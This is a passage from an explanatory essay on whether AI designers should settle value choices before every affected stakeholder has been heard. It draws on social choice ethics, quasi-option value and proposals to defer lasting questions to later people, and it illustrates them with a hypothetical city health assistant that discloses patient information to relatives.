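# Committing to value judgments before all affected stakeholders have been consulted

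## What it means to settle values before everyone affected has been heard

Value alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems act in keeping with human values. It includes technical work, such as training a system to follow a principle reliably, and the moral work of choosing that principle. One way to choose is elicitation, or finding out what people prefer or value by asking them or observing their choices. But developers can elicit views only from people they can reach, and a widely used system affects many others.

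A stakeholder in a decision about an AI system is anyone whose interests the decision affects, including people who never use the system. A stakeholder is absent if their preferences are not available when the developers decide. Absence matters because some choices are commitments, which later choices cannot undo or can undo only with great difficulty. If developers could easily reverse every choice, absence would matter little, because they could act on the preferences they knew and correct course when they learned the rest.

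In a hypothetical case, a city gets a general-purpose model from an AI company and trains it further as a health assistant that answers residents' questions about care at the public clinics. The designers consult three groups of residents on how much the assistant may tell a patient's relatives. The groups disagree, and after a vote the designers let the assistant answer any close relative who asks. A year later a fourth group moves to the city, and most of its members think relatives should be told nothing unless the patient has agreed. The city can change the rule that week, but relatives will still know what the assistant has already told them.

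### Where values enter an AI system

The designers can shape the assistant's behaviour through human feedback, written principles and deployment rules.

With human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those marks, then adjust the assistant until that model scores its answers highly. Nobody has to write a value down. If the raters prefer answers that give a worried daughter the facts, the assistant will tend to do the same. As Gabriel (2020) pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* about several methods that learn from people, designers still face a moral choice because someone decides whose behaviour or judgments go into the data.

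Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, publishes the written principles it uses in training, and they directly shape how the models behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) separates "principals", whose instructions the model should give weight to, from third parties, whose interests count but who give no instructions. The city's case fits this division awkwardly. When a daughter types a question about her father's secret, she is the user and he is the third party.

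Deployment rules come last. They are instructions that the city attaches to the finished model, and how far they reach depends on the company. OpenAI's explanation of its rulebook, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), distinguishes hard rules that neither businesses nor users can override from defaults that they can.

A deployment rule is the easiest of these to reverse, because the city can edit a paragraph and the new text applies from the next conversation. Editing a written principle is just as quick, but the model's behaviour changes only after more training, and OpenAI acknowledges that training may lag behind its rulebook. Feedback is probably the hardest to redo. The city would need new raters, new comparisons and another round of training. It would then have to check that nothing else in the model's behaviour had changed, since Askell and colleagues report that training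 even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on a model.

A system's values may also be hard to change later. Gabriel questions the "simple thesis" that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values they like afterwards. He raises the possibility that systems that learn by maximising a reward suit moral theories that add up benefits better than theories built on rights. For example, a patient's right to confidentiality is supposed to hold however much an answer would relieve the relatives, but a system trained to raise average satisfaction may not reliably respect it.

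Calling a rule "hard" describes who may override it during use, but the company can still rewrite it. Anthropic expects its document to change in important ways, and OpenAI revised its rulebook again on August 18, 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The texts are therefore among the more reversible parts of the arrangement, but revising them can't undo what the assistant has already told people.

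### Four kinds of absence

What designers could learn about an absent stakeholder, and by when, depends on why that stakeholder is absent.

People who do not exist yet are the extreme case. Nobody can survey, observe or scan them, as Baum (2020) notes in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, so designers have to rely on a stand-in, such as a person, office or model that represents absent stakeholders. Their views will become available over decades, too late for most decisions made now. They still have a stake in the city's rule, because a family that learns of a grandmother's inherited disease also learns something about grandchildren not yet born. Sometimes there will be no later chance to ask. Baum gives the example of technologically enhanced successors to humans, who might never exist if a very powerful system followed only the wishes of present humans.

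People who will become users later are alive now and have opinions, but the designers do not know who they are. The fourth group could have filled in a questionnaire where they lived before. In practice the city can ask them when they arrive, but it will still learn only part of what it needs, because some preferences form through use. *Value Change and Technological Design* (Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) cites small-scale trials of Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles. People found it intrusive even when it was collecting no information, which suggested that privacy was spatial as well as informational.

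The consultation may also have missed people who are alive now. Designers could hear from them this month by extending the consultation, so uncertainty about their views is a weak excuse. Often they go unheard because they are not users. Baum describes a self-driving car that learns how to drive from its occupants and so ignores everyone else affected by its pollution. A study he cites found that programming alone could vary energy efficiency per mile by 13%. The city's equivalent is the patient who never opens the assistant but whose relatives do.

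Some beings cannot state preferences. Animals are Baum's main example, and a clinic also treats newborns and patients in a coma. Waiting alone does not produce a statement from any of them. Researchers can observe an animal's behaviour or scan its brain, but they do not know what it is like to be a cow, so they need sweeping assumptions to infer what the cow wants from the data. Better science might help, but no one can predict when. An unconscious adult is an easier case because she may have told someone what she wanted while she still could.

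These differences affect whether to wait. Economists use the term quasi-option value for the extra expected value of delaying a commitment so that it can reflect what is learned later. This value could be large for residents whom the consultation missed, and the delay could be short. For the cow, it is close to zero unless the science advances.

### Which decisions have to come first

Designers have to decide whether absent stakeholders' views count before asking what those stakeholders want. According to Baum, designers must settle three matters in the initial design: standing (whose views or interests count in the decision), measurement (how to find out each individual's views), and aggregation (how to combine those views into one).

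Baum was responding to proposals to have an AI system take its ethics from society. One of them, "coherent extrapolated volition", would have a very powerful system work out what people would want if they were as intelligent as the system itself. Such proposals seem to excuse designers from imposing their own views. Baum objects that society has no single aggregate view to discover. The result depends on whose views count, how they are measured and how they are combined, and the system cannot make those choices for itself because they define how it would learn society's views. Democracies have the same problem when deciding who can vote, since they must first settle who takes part in that decision. Women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

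The choices can matter a great deal. On measurement, Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The rates ranged from −6%, which gives the future more weight than the present, to infinity, which gives it none, and much of the spread seems to come from how the rates were measured. On aggregation, he uses Condorcet's paradox, which is easy to reproduce in the city. Suppose each group has one vote on three possible rules. Under "open", the assistant answers any close relative. Under "consent", it answers only if the patient has agreed. Under "named", it answers one relative whom the family has picked.

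| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | open | consent | named |
| B | consent | named | open |
| C | named | open | consent |
| D (arrives a year later) | consent | named | open |

Among A, B and C, open beats consent by two votes to one, consent beats named, and named beats open. There is no overall winner, so the order of voting decides. The designers happened to put consent against named first and then the winner, consent, against open, which gave them open. Had they started with open against named, they would have ended with consent. Once group D votes, consent beats named by three to one and ties with open, while open loses to named by three to one. The late arrivals would have broken the deadlock, and against the rule the city adopted. (Giving each group one vote was itself a choice about aggregation. If group A made up 60% of residents, a count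 by heads would have produced open whatever the others thought.)

Baum is right that designers must settle all three matters before they start, but that does not make their decisions permanent. In his own example, women's suffrage, people reopened a decision about standing.

Aggregation is the easiest to reopen. If the city kept each group's rankings, it can recount them in minutes under a different method. It can't do this if it pooled everyone's judgments into one body of training feedback without recording who gave each one.

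The designers can reopen measurement by asking again in a different way, but the results will be imperfect because people will have lived with the assistant for a year, and some will have come to expect what it does. Unless someone recorded people's answers before they used the assistant, the designers can no longer get them.

Standing depends on who controls amendments. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the rulebook, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final text. The public can send feedback, and the company says this has led to many changes. A newcomer to such a system can influence the rules but has no vote on them. Giving a group standing can also be hard to reverse. Baum worries about AI systems that can copy themselves. If each copy had standing and an equal say, the copies could outvote everyone else, and the people who had let them in could no longer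 change the rule.

The part of Baum's argument that holds up is narrower than his phrasing suggests, but still important. Designers have to choose a starting point, and the people who have standing at the start usually control how others gain standing.

### Why doing nothing is also a decision

If a cautious designer makes no rule about relatives until everyone affected has been heard, the assistant will still have to answer the daughter's question or decline. Its response will then come from whatever the company and the raters trained into it. Baum makes the same point about self-driving cars, which need default settings because some occupants will never choose any.

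Programming the assistant to refuse does not avoid the problem either. A daughter who gives her father his tablets may not learn that the dose has changed. A son may hear of a terminal illness only after the funeral, when withholding the news is as irreversible as disclosing it would have been. Keeping the assistant offline leaves disclosure to the habits of clinic receptionists, and nobody was consulted about those habits either. Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'" and that, when deciding whether to shape a model's character at all, "even inaction is a kind of action".

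Withholding information still has an advantage because, while the patient is alive, the assistant can usually disclose it later, but it can never take back a disclosure. OpenAI's guidance on side effects likewise favours reversible approaches, weighed against finishing the task quickly and well. For the city, refusing is probably the better interim rule in most cases. But it burdens relatives who look after someone at home, and the designers owe them a justification as much as they owe one to the fourth group.

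### Three families of answer

Designers who have to act before everyone has spoken can try to choose whatever leaves the most options open later. For example, the city's assistant could offer to contact the patient before it answers the daughter. Designers can instead hold back a reserve, a share of resources, votes or weight left unassigned for people who have not yet arrived. The city might leave a seat empty on the panel that sets disclosure rules, or save part of the consultation budget. How large the reserve should be is a question for mathematical models of late arrivals. Or designers can decide now and aim for revisability, meaning that people can change the decision easily and completely after it has taken effect.

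In *Design for value change* (2018), van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, described a related problem in engineering, where methods for building values into technology paid little attention to how values change once people use it. Van Der Weij and colleagues, van de Poel among them, later sorted such changes into five types. A new value can emerge, as sustainability did for energy technology. An existing value can become relevant to a product, as health did for wind turbines once neighbours complained of the noise. Values can also change in priority, in meaning, or in the concrete requirements that designers derive from them. The type of change matters in practice. The designers could give patient privacy more weight if newcomers to the city simply cared more about it, but changing the weights would not capture a belief that medical secrets belong to the household and not to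 the patient.

The same paper recommends three design strategies, which match the three families only roughly. Adaptable design lets people alter the product, as with software settings, and is close to revisability. Flexibility in use leaves the product unchanged but lets people use it in different ways, as with a thermostat that can be set by hand. This keeps options open and would suit the city well, because each patient could state at registration who may hear what. The designers would then need a rule only for patients who state nothing, though there may be many of them.

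Value robustness means choosing a design that stays "good enough" if people come to rank or understand the relevant values differently. Van Der Weij and colleagues suggest finding one by scoring each option against several sets of values and choosing the option with the best average. But that option may not be good enough under every set of values. Suppose a disclosure rule scores 10 out of 10 for each of the three original groups and 0 for the fourth. Its average of 7.5 beats a rule that scores 7 for everybody, but only the second rule is good enough for all four groups. If the 0 represents disclosed secrets that nobody can take back, the average seems to be the wrong test. The method also requires designers to guess in advance which other sets of values to include.

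None of these strategies sets anything aside for particular people, so the reserve has the weakest engineering precedent. The closest is over-design, which *Designing value robust circular systems through changeability* lists as one way for a system to keep delivering value without being altered as needs change. Spare capacity in a machine benefits whoever later uses it, but it doesn't give them a say, as an empty seat on a panel does. A reserve also works only for things that can be divided, such as seats or a budget, so the city cannot use one for the disclosure of a diagnosis.

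In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel (2023) puts most weight on revisability. AI systems that keep learning after release can drift away from the values their designers intended, so he proposes "meta-values", such as reversibility and transparency, to govern how a system may change. Storing earlier versions is one way to make changes reversible. He also wants designers to leave room for future users to intervene and set their own priorities. But the meta-values have to be immutable, so designers make a permanent decision at the start to keep values open, much as Baum would expect.

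Van de Poel asks that the evolution of a system be reversible, but considers it unrealistic to ask the same of all its consequences. The city could restore last year's assistant in an afternoon, but relatives would still know what they had learned. Designers can limit the number of consequences at first, which is why Van Der Weij and colleagues advise small-scale experiments before a large release that may be hard to reverse. A trial at one clinic would greatly reduce the number of disclosures made before the fourth group could object. However, it would have to run for a year to include that group, and relatives at all the other clinics would go without answers in the meantime.

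## When it pays to wait for missing preferences

If the city waits a year to hear from the fourth group, relatives go a year without answers. In the 1970s, economists writing about land worked out when a delay like this is worthwhile. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), Henry studied a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests, and proved that planners who replace an uncertain future value with its average make irreversible decisions too often, even if they do not mind risk. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the term quasi-option value in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974).

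The average is misleading because the forest may prove either extremely valuable or nearly worthless. Planners who weigh the road against the forest's average value overlook that they could wait to find out which it is before deciding whether to build.

Sometimes the planners don't know what other people will value. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) describes an authority that must decide whether to control pollution in a lake. If it acts now and later learns that future generations care little about the lake, it can let the pollution resume. But if it does nothing and the lake suffers irreversible damage, it can't undo that damage when it learns that they care a great deal. The city's designers face the same asymmetry, because they can disclose later what they withhold now.

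### A decision in two periods

Michael Hanemann put the argument into a compact notation, which *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) applies to a tract of wild land. In the first period, the planner either develops the land (d₁ = 1) or leaves it alone (d₁ = 0). Development is permanent, but a planner who leaves the land alone can choose again in the next period (d₂). B₁ is the net benefit in the first period, B₂ is the net benefit afterwards, and θ is whatever the planner does not yet know about B₂.

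In the city, "developing" means adopting the rule that lets the assistant answer any close relative. The city could easily edit the rule on its own, so suppose that it comes with a long contract that fixes it at every clinic. The unknown θ is whether the fourth group will accept the rule. The designers put the chance at 0.6. (In the story most of the group turned out to object, but at the start the designers have only the odds.)

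The values below are invented. Adopting the rule now brings a benefit of 6 in the first year. In later years it brings 30 if the group accepts it and −25 if the group objects. The −25 includes the harm from revealing secrets, which can't be undone. Refusing to answer relatives counts as 0.

| Choice in the first year | First year | Later, if the group accepts (0.6) | Later, if it objects (0.4) | Expected total |
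|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | 6 | 30 | −25 | 14 |
| Wait and learn the group's view | 0 | 30 | 0 | 18 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0 | 30 | −25 | 8 |

If the city waits and learns nothing, it adopts the rule a year later anyway, because the later benefits are still 8 on average. It has lost the first year's 6 for no gain. If it learns the group's view, it adopts the rule only if the group accepts it.

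In Hanemann's notation, a hat marks the value of waiting when the planner will learn θ before the second choice, and a star marks the value when the planner will not:

$$\hat{V}(0) = B_1(0) + E[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\, B_2(1,\theta)\}] = 18$$

$$V^*(0) = B_1(0) + \max\{E[B_2(0,\theta)],\, E[B_2(1,\theta)]\} = 8$$

Here E is the average over the possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities. The two lines differ only in the order of operations. A planner who will learn θ picks the better action for each value, and the formula then averages the results, while a planner who will not learn θ has to average first and pick one action for all values. Picking an action for each value never does worse on average, which Fisher (1997) derives from Jensen's inequality in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*.

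Quasi-option value is the difference between the two, 18 − 8 = 10. All of it comes from the 0.4 chance that the group objects, in which case the city avoids a loss of 25. Committing is worth 14 whether or not the city later learns the group's view, because by then it can't use the information. Waiting gains 10 in quasi-option value and gives up 6 in benefits, so it is worth 4 more than committing.

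A positive quasi-option value is not enough to justify waiting. If the rule brought 12 in the first year instead of 6, committing would be worth 20 and waiting would still be worth 18, although the quasi-option value would remain 10. Arrow and Fisher say explicitly that an irreversible action can still be the right one.

Writers use "quasi-option value" for different quantities. A related "option value" in finance, from the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, measures how much better off a decision maker is with the option to wait than with a choice between now and never. For the city, that is 18 − 14 = 4. Its quasi-option value is 10, so the two concepts differ, although Fisher argued that they are equivalent. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains that quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that the city waits, while the Dixit–Pindyck value is the net gain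 from waiting, given that the city will learn. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis, defines the term in a way that would also give 4. The distinction matters in practice because a Dixit–Pindyck value above zero means that the city should wait, while a quasi-option value above zero may not. The EA Forum's *Option value*, an encyclopaedia entry for people interested in effective altruism, warns that "positive option value" is ambiguous unless the writer says which concept they mean.

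Fisher and Hanemann's example shows that the effect can matter even when expected future benefits clearly favor development. A perennial wild relative of corn survives in a remote part of Jalisco, Mexico, and breeders might one day use it to make a cheaper crop. In their partly hypothetical calculation, preserving the land had only a one in four chance of bringing any future benefit from the plant. The expected future benefits were about 0.76 billion dollars from preservation and 3.11 billion from development. The option value was still 0.328 billion, so the planner should develop at once only if the immediate benefits of development exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount.

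Estimates from real cases are scarce, and they differ. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation problems, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, respondents valued being able to wait and learn at more than 75% of what they would pay for the cleanup.

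### What makes waiting worthwhile

Waiting has quasi-option value only if the designers are uncertain, the choice is hard to undo, and they might learn more by waiting.

If the city knew what the fourth group wanted, it would do whatever suited that group. But even when the city is uncertain, the uncertainty can be too small to justify a delay. On the city's figures, waiting is better than committing as long as the chance of acceptance is below 0.76. At 0.8, committing is worth 25 and waiting is worth 24.

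The designers can also use this to decide when to stop consulting. Fisher and Hanemann's work on pollution allows for several periods, and the authority learns a little more in each. Suppose a first round of interviews raises the city's estimate from 0.6 to 0.8 and another round would take another year. If the payoffs are otherwise the same, the designers should go ahead, even though they still put the chance that the group will object at one in five.

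Irreversibility is a matter of degree. Suppose the city could drop the rule after a year, with a loss of *c* from leaving the contract and from any harm by the first year's disclosures that it could not repair. If *c* is below 25, the city would drop the rule whenever the group objected, so committing would be worth 24 − 0.4*c*. Waiting is worth 18, so the city should commit if *c* is below 15 and wait if it is above. If *c* were zero, the city would lose 6 by waiting, because it could learn whether the group objects just as well with the rule in force.

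Learning is the condition that designers are most likely to take for granted. Let *q* be the chance that the later consultation reveals the group's view and the city acts on it. Waiting is then worth 8 + 10*q*, which exceeds 14 only if *q* is above 0.6. This threshold is hard to meet because both events must happen. If the consultation has an 80% chance of revealing the group's view, and the city then has a 70% chance of acting on it, *q* is 0.56 and the city should not wait.

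A consultation can also give the wrong answer, which is worse than giving none. Suppose it always gives an answer and the city always follows it, but the answer is wrong one time in five, whichever view the group holds. Waiting is then worth 12.4, less than committing. The answer would have to be right about 86% of the time for waiting to be the better choice. How often real consultations are that accurate is an empirical question.

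For waiting to pay, what the designers learn must also be able to change what they do. *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation* (Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal, 1998) models a society that uses up a fixed stock of a resource such as oil. At some unknown date, people's taste for the resource becomes stronger or weaker. If the possible increase and decrease balance out on average, the best plan is the same as if tastes never changed, so the society has no reason to save more in case its descendants value the resource more highly.

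This result, which seems to contradict Arrow and Fisher, follows from how tastes change in the model. In this version, the change multiplies the value of all consumption by the same factor. People who value oil twice as much will still spread the remaining oil over time in the same way, so learning of the change gives them no reason to use it faster or slower. In a second version, people also value the stock itself, as they might value a forest for being there. Uncertainty about their tastes can then justify conserving either more or less, depending on the odds.

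An argument from unknown preferences needs more than the possibility that future people may care more about something than we do. For resources like the oil, Beltratti and colleagues conclude that we have to expect them to care more on average. The city is in a different position because the fourth group's answer would decide whether it adopted the rule at all. If the designers would adopt the rule whatever the group said, they would gain nothing by asking first.

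### Learning by waiting and learning by acting

So far, the designers have learned the fourth group's view whether or not they launched the assistant. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. The economist Myrick Freeman had objected that planners sometimes get the information only by developing the resource. Replying in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), Fisher and Hanemann agreed that this "dependent learning" strengthens the case for some development. An oil company probably has to drill exploratory wells to learn whether there is oil off the California coast, but a biologist can study whether a forest plant has medicinal uses without clearing any forest.

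They thought the biologist's situation was more common in environmental decisions, but that seems less safe to assume for AI systems. The fourth group resembles the forest plant, because the city can interview its members when they arrive even if no assistant exists. But some preferences form only through use, as the trials of Google Glass suggested, and a questionnaire about an imaginary assistant may not uncover them. Later users may also appear only after a launch, since nobody can identify the users of a product that does not exist. For them *q* is zero, so waiting is worth 8 and committing is worth 14. A designer who keeps postponing the launch loses benefits without learning anything.

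A full launch does not solve the problem either, because it reveals what users think only after the city has signed the contract. The designers need a way to act that lets them learn something about users' views before they commit.

Suppose the city runs a reversible pilot at one fifth of the full scale, and it reveals the group's view by the end of the year. The pilot brings a fifth of the first year's benefit, 1.2, and the city can then choose as well as if it had waited and learned the group's view, which is worth 18. The total is 19.2, more than either committing or waiting. The pilot is better than committing if it has more than a 48% chance of revealing the group's view.

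However, the pilot at the clinic is not fully reversible, because relatives will remember what the assistant tells them. If a fifth of the harm became permanent whenever the group objected, the pilot would be worth 17.2. That is still better than committing, and much better than waiting if the city learns nothing by waiting. But waiting would be worth 18 if the city could learn the group's view from interviews alone, so in that case it should interview the group instead of running a live trial.

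Permanent harm also changes how large the pilot should be. If the effects are fully reversible, a larger pilot is better because it brings more benefit in the first year. When the harm lasts, each extra tenth of the full scale adds 0.6 in benefits and 1 in expected harm, so the city wants the smallest pilot that will still be informative. Fisher and Hanemann stressed this question of size in their reply to Freeman, who had assumed that any development, however small, would reveal everything. If that were true here, the city could test the assistant on a handful of families. But if one clinic is too small to include many members of the fourth group, the designers may need several clinics.

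Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, analyzes a similar choice for a firm deciding when to adopt AI while the technology improves by an uncertain amount. The firm can deploy a system now, run a pilot, or wait. If it deploys now, it pays a cost that it can't recover, and its system captures only part of the later improvement. In one example, the system captures a fifth of the improvement, and the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and deploying now −0.098, in arbitrary units. If the system captures four fifths, deploying now is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice. As with the cost of dropping the city's rule, a commitment needs less caution beforehand if it can adapt well to later developments.

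The model concerns the firm's profits, so harm to a patient whose relatives use the system would matter only if it cost the firm money. The model's pilot also differs from the city's because it earns no operating income and builds the firm's skills by a known amount instead of revealing what anyone wants. Tewari, who works at a firm that invests in AI companies, chose the numbers to illustrate the theory and did not estimate them from real businesses.

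One piece of Tewari's advice does carry over to the city. A firm should know what observation would lead it to move from a pilot to full deployment, and what would lead it to abandon the system. The designers could announce before the trial that they will drop the rule if, say, more than a third of the fourth group's patients object to it. This would raise the chance that the city acts on what it learns, and so raise *q*. Without such a commitment, officials who have spent a year on the pilot may find reasons to continue it regardless of what the patients say.

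### What the calculation leaves open

The city's figures combine everyone's gains and losses into one number. Someone has to decide whose gains and losses count, and that decision can remove the case for waiting. Suppose the 30 consists of 24 for the three original groups and 6 for the fourth, while the −25 consists of the same 24 for the original groups and −49 for the fourth. If the fourth group has no standing, committing is worth 6 + 24 = 30 and waiting is worth 24. The fourth group's view is as uncertain as before, but learning it has no value to designers who would ignore it. Quasi-option value therefore depends on standing, which, as Baum argued, designers have to settle first.

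The probabilities are even harder to justify. The designers' decision changes when the chance of acceptance passes 0.76, and it is hard to see how they could tell 0.7 from 0.8 for people they have never met. They might look at surveys from places newcomers usually come from, or at how earlier arrivals reacted to similar rules. They have much less evidence about people a century from now. The OECD discusses this difficulty for climate change, where nobody knows the odds of some catastrophes, and points out that waiting may still help if it produces better information about those odds. But the designers need an initial estimate to judge whether the wait is worthwhile. A group they have not thought of is even worse off, because its objection is not among the cases they consider.

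The calculation also assumes that whoever decides later will use the new information well, although they could have worse values than the present deciders. It also gives later benefits the same weight as immediate ones. If the designers valued later benefits at less than 60% of immediate ones, they would commit now.

Waiting can also do lasting harm, as it does to the son who hears of an illness only after the funeral. In Fisher and Hanemann's lake example, too, the irreversible damage comes from failing to act. Refusal has a value of 0 in the table, but if a year of refusals caused more than 4 in lasting harm, the city would do better to commit. The OECD makes the same point about climate policy. Delay may keep a government from spending money it could never recover, but the planet keeps warming in the meantime.

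The expected total also leaves out how the losses and benefits are distributed. While the city waits, the loss of 6 falls mainly on relatives who look after someone at home, and the benefit of the delay goes mainly to patients in the fourth group, who may not have arrived yet. The total would be the same if the loss were spread thinly over thousands of families or fell entirely on a few. The designers can at least reduce the loss. Suppose that recording patients' wishes at registration recovered half of the first year's benefit and caused no lasting harm. Waiting would then lose 3 instead of 6, and it would be the better choice whenever *q* was above 0.3. The remaining loss would fall on the relatives of patients who had stated no preference, including those who arrived at the clinic unconscious and could not state one.

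## Whether lasting value questions should be left to later people

The designers could work out whether to wait because they knew what to ask the fourth group and roughly when they could ask. Some value questions have no date by which everyone affected can be consulted. If people build AI systems far more capable than themselves, whoever directs those systems may be able to decide, for centuries to come, which beings have rights or how much suffering a society may accept for the sake of other goods. Several philosophers and AI researchers argue that people alive now should leave such questions open and concentrate on making sure that somebody is around to answer them later.

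### The case for deferral

The case for leaving lasting value questions to later people starts from the fact that people can be wrong about morality. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, asks readers to imagine that the Romans had permanently fixed their morals two thousand years ago. Slavery would presumably still be lawful. People today probably hold some views that their descendants will find just as shocking, and they can't tell which. Value lock-in, a state in which the values guiding a system or society can no longer readily change, is therefore dangerous even when the values seem good to the people who lock them in.

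Soares thinks advanced AI will probably destroy humanity unless someone prevents it, and he sees no competent international body ready to do so. A small group may therefore have to act for everyone. When critics ask why a few people should get so much control, Soares agrees that they should not decide how the future goes. He wants them to remove the immediate danger and then leave that decision to some process that allows for moral growth, without influencing the outcome themselves.

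He gives three reasons to think this could work. Once nobody can destroy the world tomorrow, humanity can take its time. Most people would do worse by their own standards if they locked in their present morals, so even a selfish group has some reason to hold back. Finally, he thinks a group competent enough to align a very powerful AI would probably be willing to give up control of the outcome. This last reason seems weak, because engineering skill is poor evidence of a willingness to surrender power, and the group would be judging its own case.

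The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have described a possible process for deciding these questions later, called the "long reflection". Humanity would first make its own destruction very unlikely. It would then spend as long as it needed, perhaps centuries, working out what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible on a large scale, such as settling other star systems. Most people would carry on with ordinary life in the meantime.

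The Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, envisions a more modest role for AI. Its researchers hope AI systems will give people the time and safety to work out what they want, and preserve their options in the meantime. In their view, AI may help with the thinking, but people should choose when and how, and should not have to accept whatever effect it has on their values just to keep up with competitors.

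### Computing the answer instead

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, proposed a faster route in 2004. Under his coherent extrapolated volition, which Baum criticised, an AI system would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had spent longer growing up together. The system would act where these wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. It would in effect forecast the result of a long reflection, so people would not have to wait for one.

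The two plans can lead to opposite actions. Suppose a father forbids the city's assistant to tell his daughter about his illness because he is ashamed of it, and he would lose that shame if he understood the illness better. An assistant that followed his extrapolated wishes would tell her, while one that deferred to him would keep the secret and perhaps offer him something to read about the illness. Telling her may be better, but the father can't check that he would want this, because he doesn't yet have the understanding that would change his mind.

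Humanity would have the same difficulty with a forecast of its own wishes. Baum (2024) writes in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that Yudkowsky's system could defer to people's actual votes, but only "when people are grown enough to handle it". Someone, presumably the system, would have to judge when people had reached that point.

Yudkowsky's plan must also specify whose wishes count. He would start with everyone alive when the system is switched on, which leaves out the dead, the unborn and animals. He argues that the forecast will protect those others if living people would care about them after thinking harder. That may well be true, but their protection would then depend on other people's concern. In the city, the fourth group's privacy would be safe only if groups A, B and C cared about it on reflection.

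Counting only the living also creates an incentive to kill, which Baum illustrates with two countries. The first builds a powerful AI that follows the combined values of all living humans. The second spends its money on weapons instead and kills everyone in the first country. The AI then follows the killers' values. Designers could remove this incentive by counting everyone who was alive on some past date, but that would exclude everyone born since.

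### If later people choose badly

Leaving a question open helps only if the people who later answer it answer well. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, an essay from the effective altruism community, raises this objection to a related claim. The claim is that humanity should survive so that its descendants can decide, with better knowledge, whether civilisation ought to continue. The essay argues that people in a truly terrible future would be very unlikely to have the motivation or coordination to end it. It quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who expect most future harm to come from indifferent or malicious agents. Such agents would make worse decisions than people would today.

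Lukas Gloor, another writer quoted in the essay, notes that if careful altruists end up in charge, they will already have averted most bad futures, so deferring to them helps where help is least needed. He still sees some value in keeping the option open, because some risks will remain even after long reflection and later people will know more about the world. A commenter on the essay is more pessimistic, arguing that even thoughtful humans in full control might endorse harsh retribution or accept enormous suffering for the sake of some greater good. The commenter thinks the argument for keeping options open works best when the person keeping them open will also be the one who chooses.

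The city's council can limit the damage without settling everything. Suppose it could set a lasting disclosure rule worth 6 to residents, or leave the whole matter to the next council. A conscientious council would consult everybody and find a rule worth 10, but an indifferent one would sell the patients' records to insurers, an outcome worth −40. Leaving everything open is then better only if the chance of a conscientious council is above 92%.

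But the present council could permanently ban the sale of records and leave everything else open. If an indifferent council bound by the ban achieves 0, this option is better than the fixed rule whenever the chance of a conscientious council is above 60%. On these figures, it is never worse than leaving everything open.

A partial commitment of this kind suits people who think some values need protection now, before there is general agreement. Its drawback is that the ban must also bind the conscientious council, which might one day have a good reason to let cancer researchers pay for access. MacAskill calls the general difficulty the "lock-in paradox", meaning that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

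The easiest commitments to defend are those that later people would need in order to correct mistakes, such as free argument and a way to remove their rulers. The case for a permanent ban on torture has to rest on the wrong of torture itself, because a society could keep revising its values while it tortured a few people. That case is strong, but anyone who makes it should acknowledge that they are answering a moral question on behalf of later people.

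### Who pays for the wait, and who rules during it

If an advanced AI could find cures for common diseases, keeping it switched off during a century of reflection would mean that people die whom it could have saved. Defenders of deferral can reply that they want to postpone only the steps that lock in values, and that medicine can go ahead. This seems right for a particular drug, but it is less convincing for the AI that designs the drug if that AI also gives its owner a lasting advantage over everyone else.

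Some philosophers would answer the objection by pointing to the size of the future. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill argue that so many people may live later that the best ways of helping them usually outweigh other moral considerations. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, denies that larger stakes always have this effect. He uses a well-known example in which Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, getting painful electric shocks, and rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Many people think they should free him however many viewers are watching, even if the viewers' lost enjoyment would add up to more than his pain.

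Greaves and MacAskill accept that a similar worry may apply to their own view, because efforts to improve the distant future typically give each of a vast number of possible people a very small chance of a large benefit. A patient who would die during the delay can compare herself to Jones. The comparison is imperfect, since permanent tyranny, unlike a lost hour of football, would be a terrible harm to those who lived under it. Still, it suggests that defenders of deferral cannot justify every delay by counting future people, and that they need to keep the delay short or limit what it covers.

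Someone also has to hold power while everyone else reflects. Soares's plan requires a group strong enough to stop every dangerous AI project in the world. The economist Robin Hanson has similarly objected that the long reflection would need a powerful world government to prevent irreversible changes for so long. Such a group or government would not be neutral, because it would decide who took part in the discussion, which experiments were too risky to allow and when the reflection was over, and children would grow up under its rules in the meantime.

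The best defence of using a caretaker is that every alternative also gives power to somebody, and a caretaker with narrow duties and a fixed end date has less power than a founder who picks the final values. The weak point is the end date, because it is hard to see who could make the caretaker leave if it has already disarmed everyone who might resist.

### Choices that change the people who judge them

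Even if the caretaker does leave, the people who then decide will have grown up with the results of earlier choices, and those choices may have shaped what they want.

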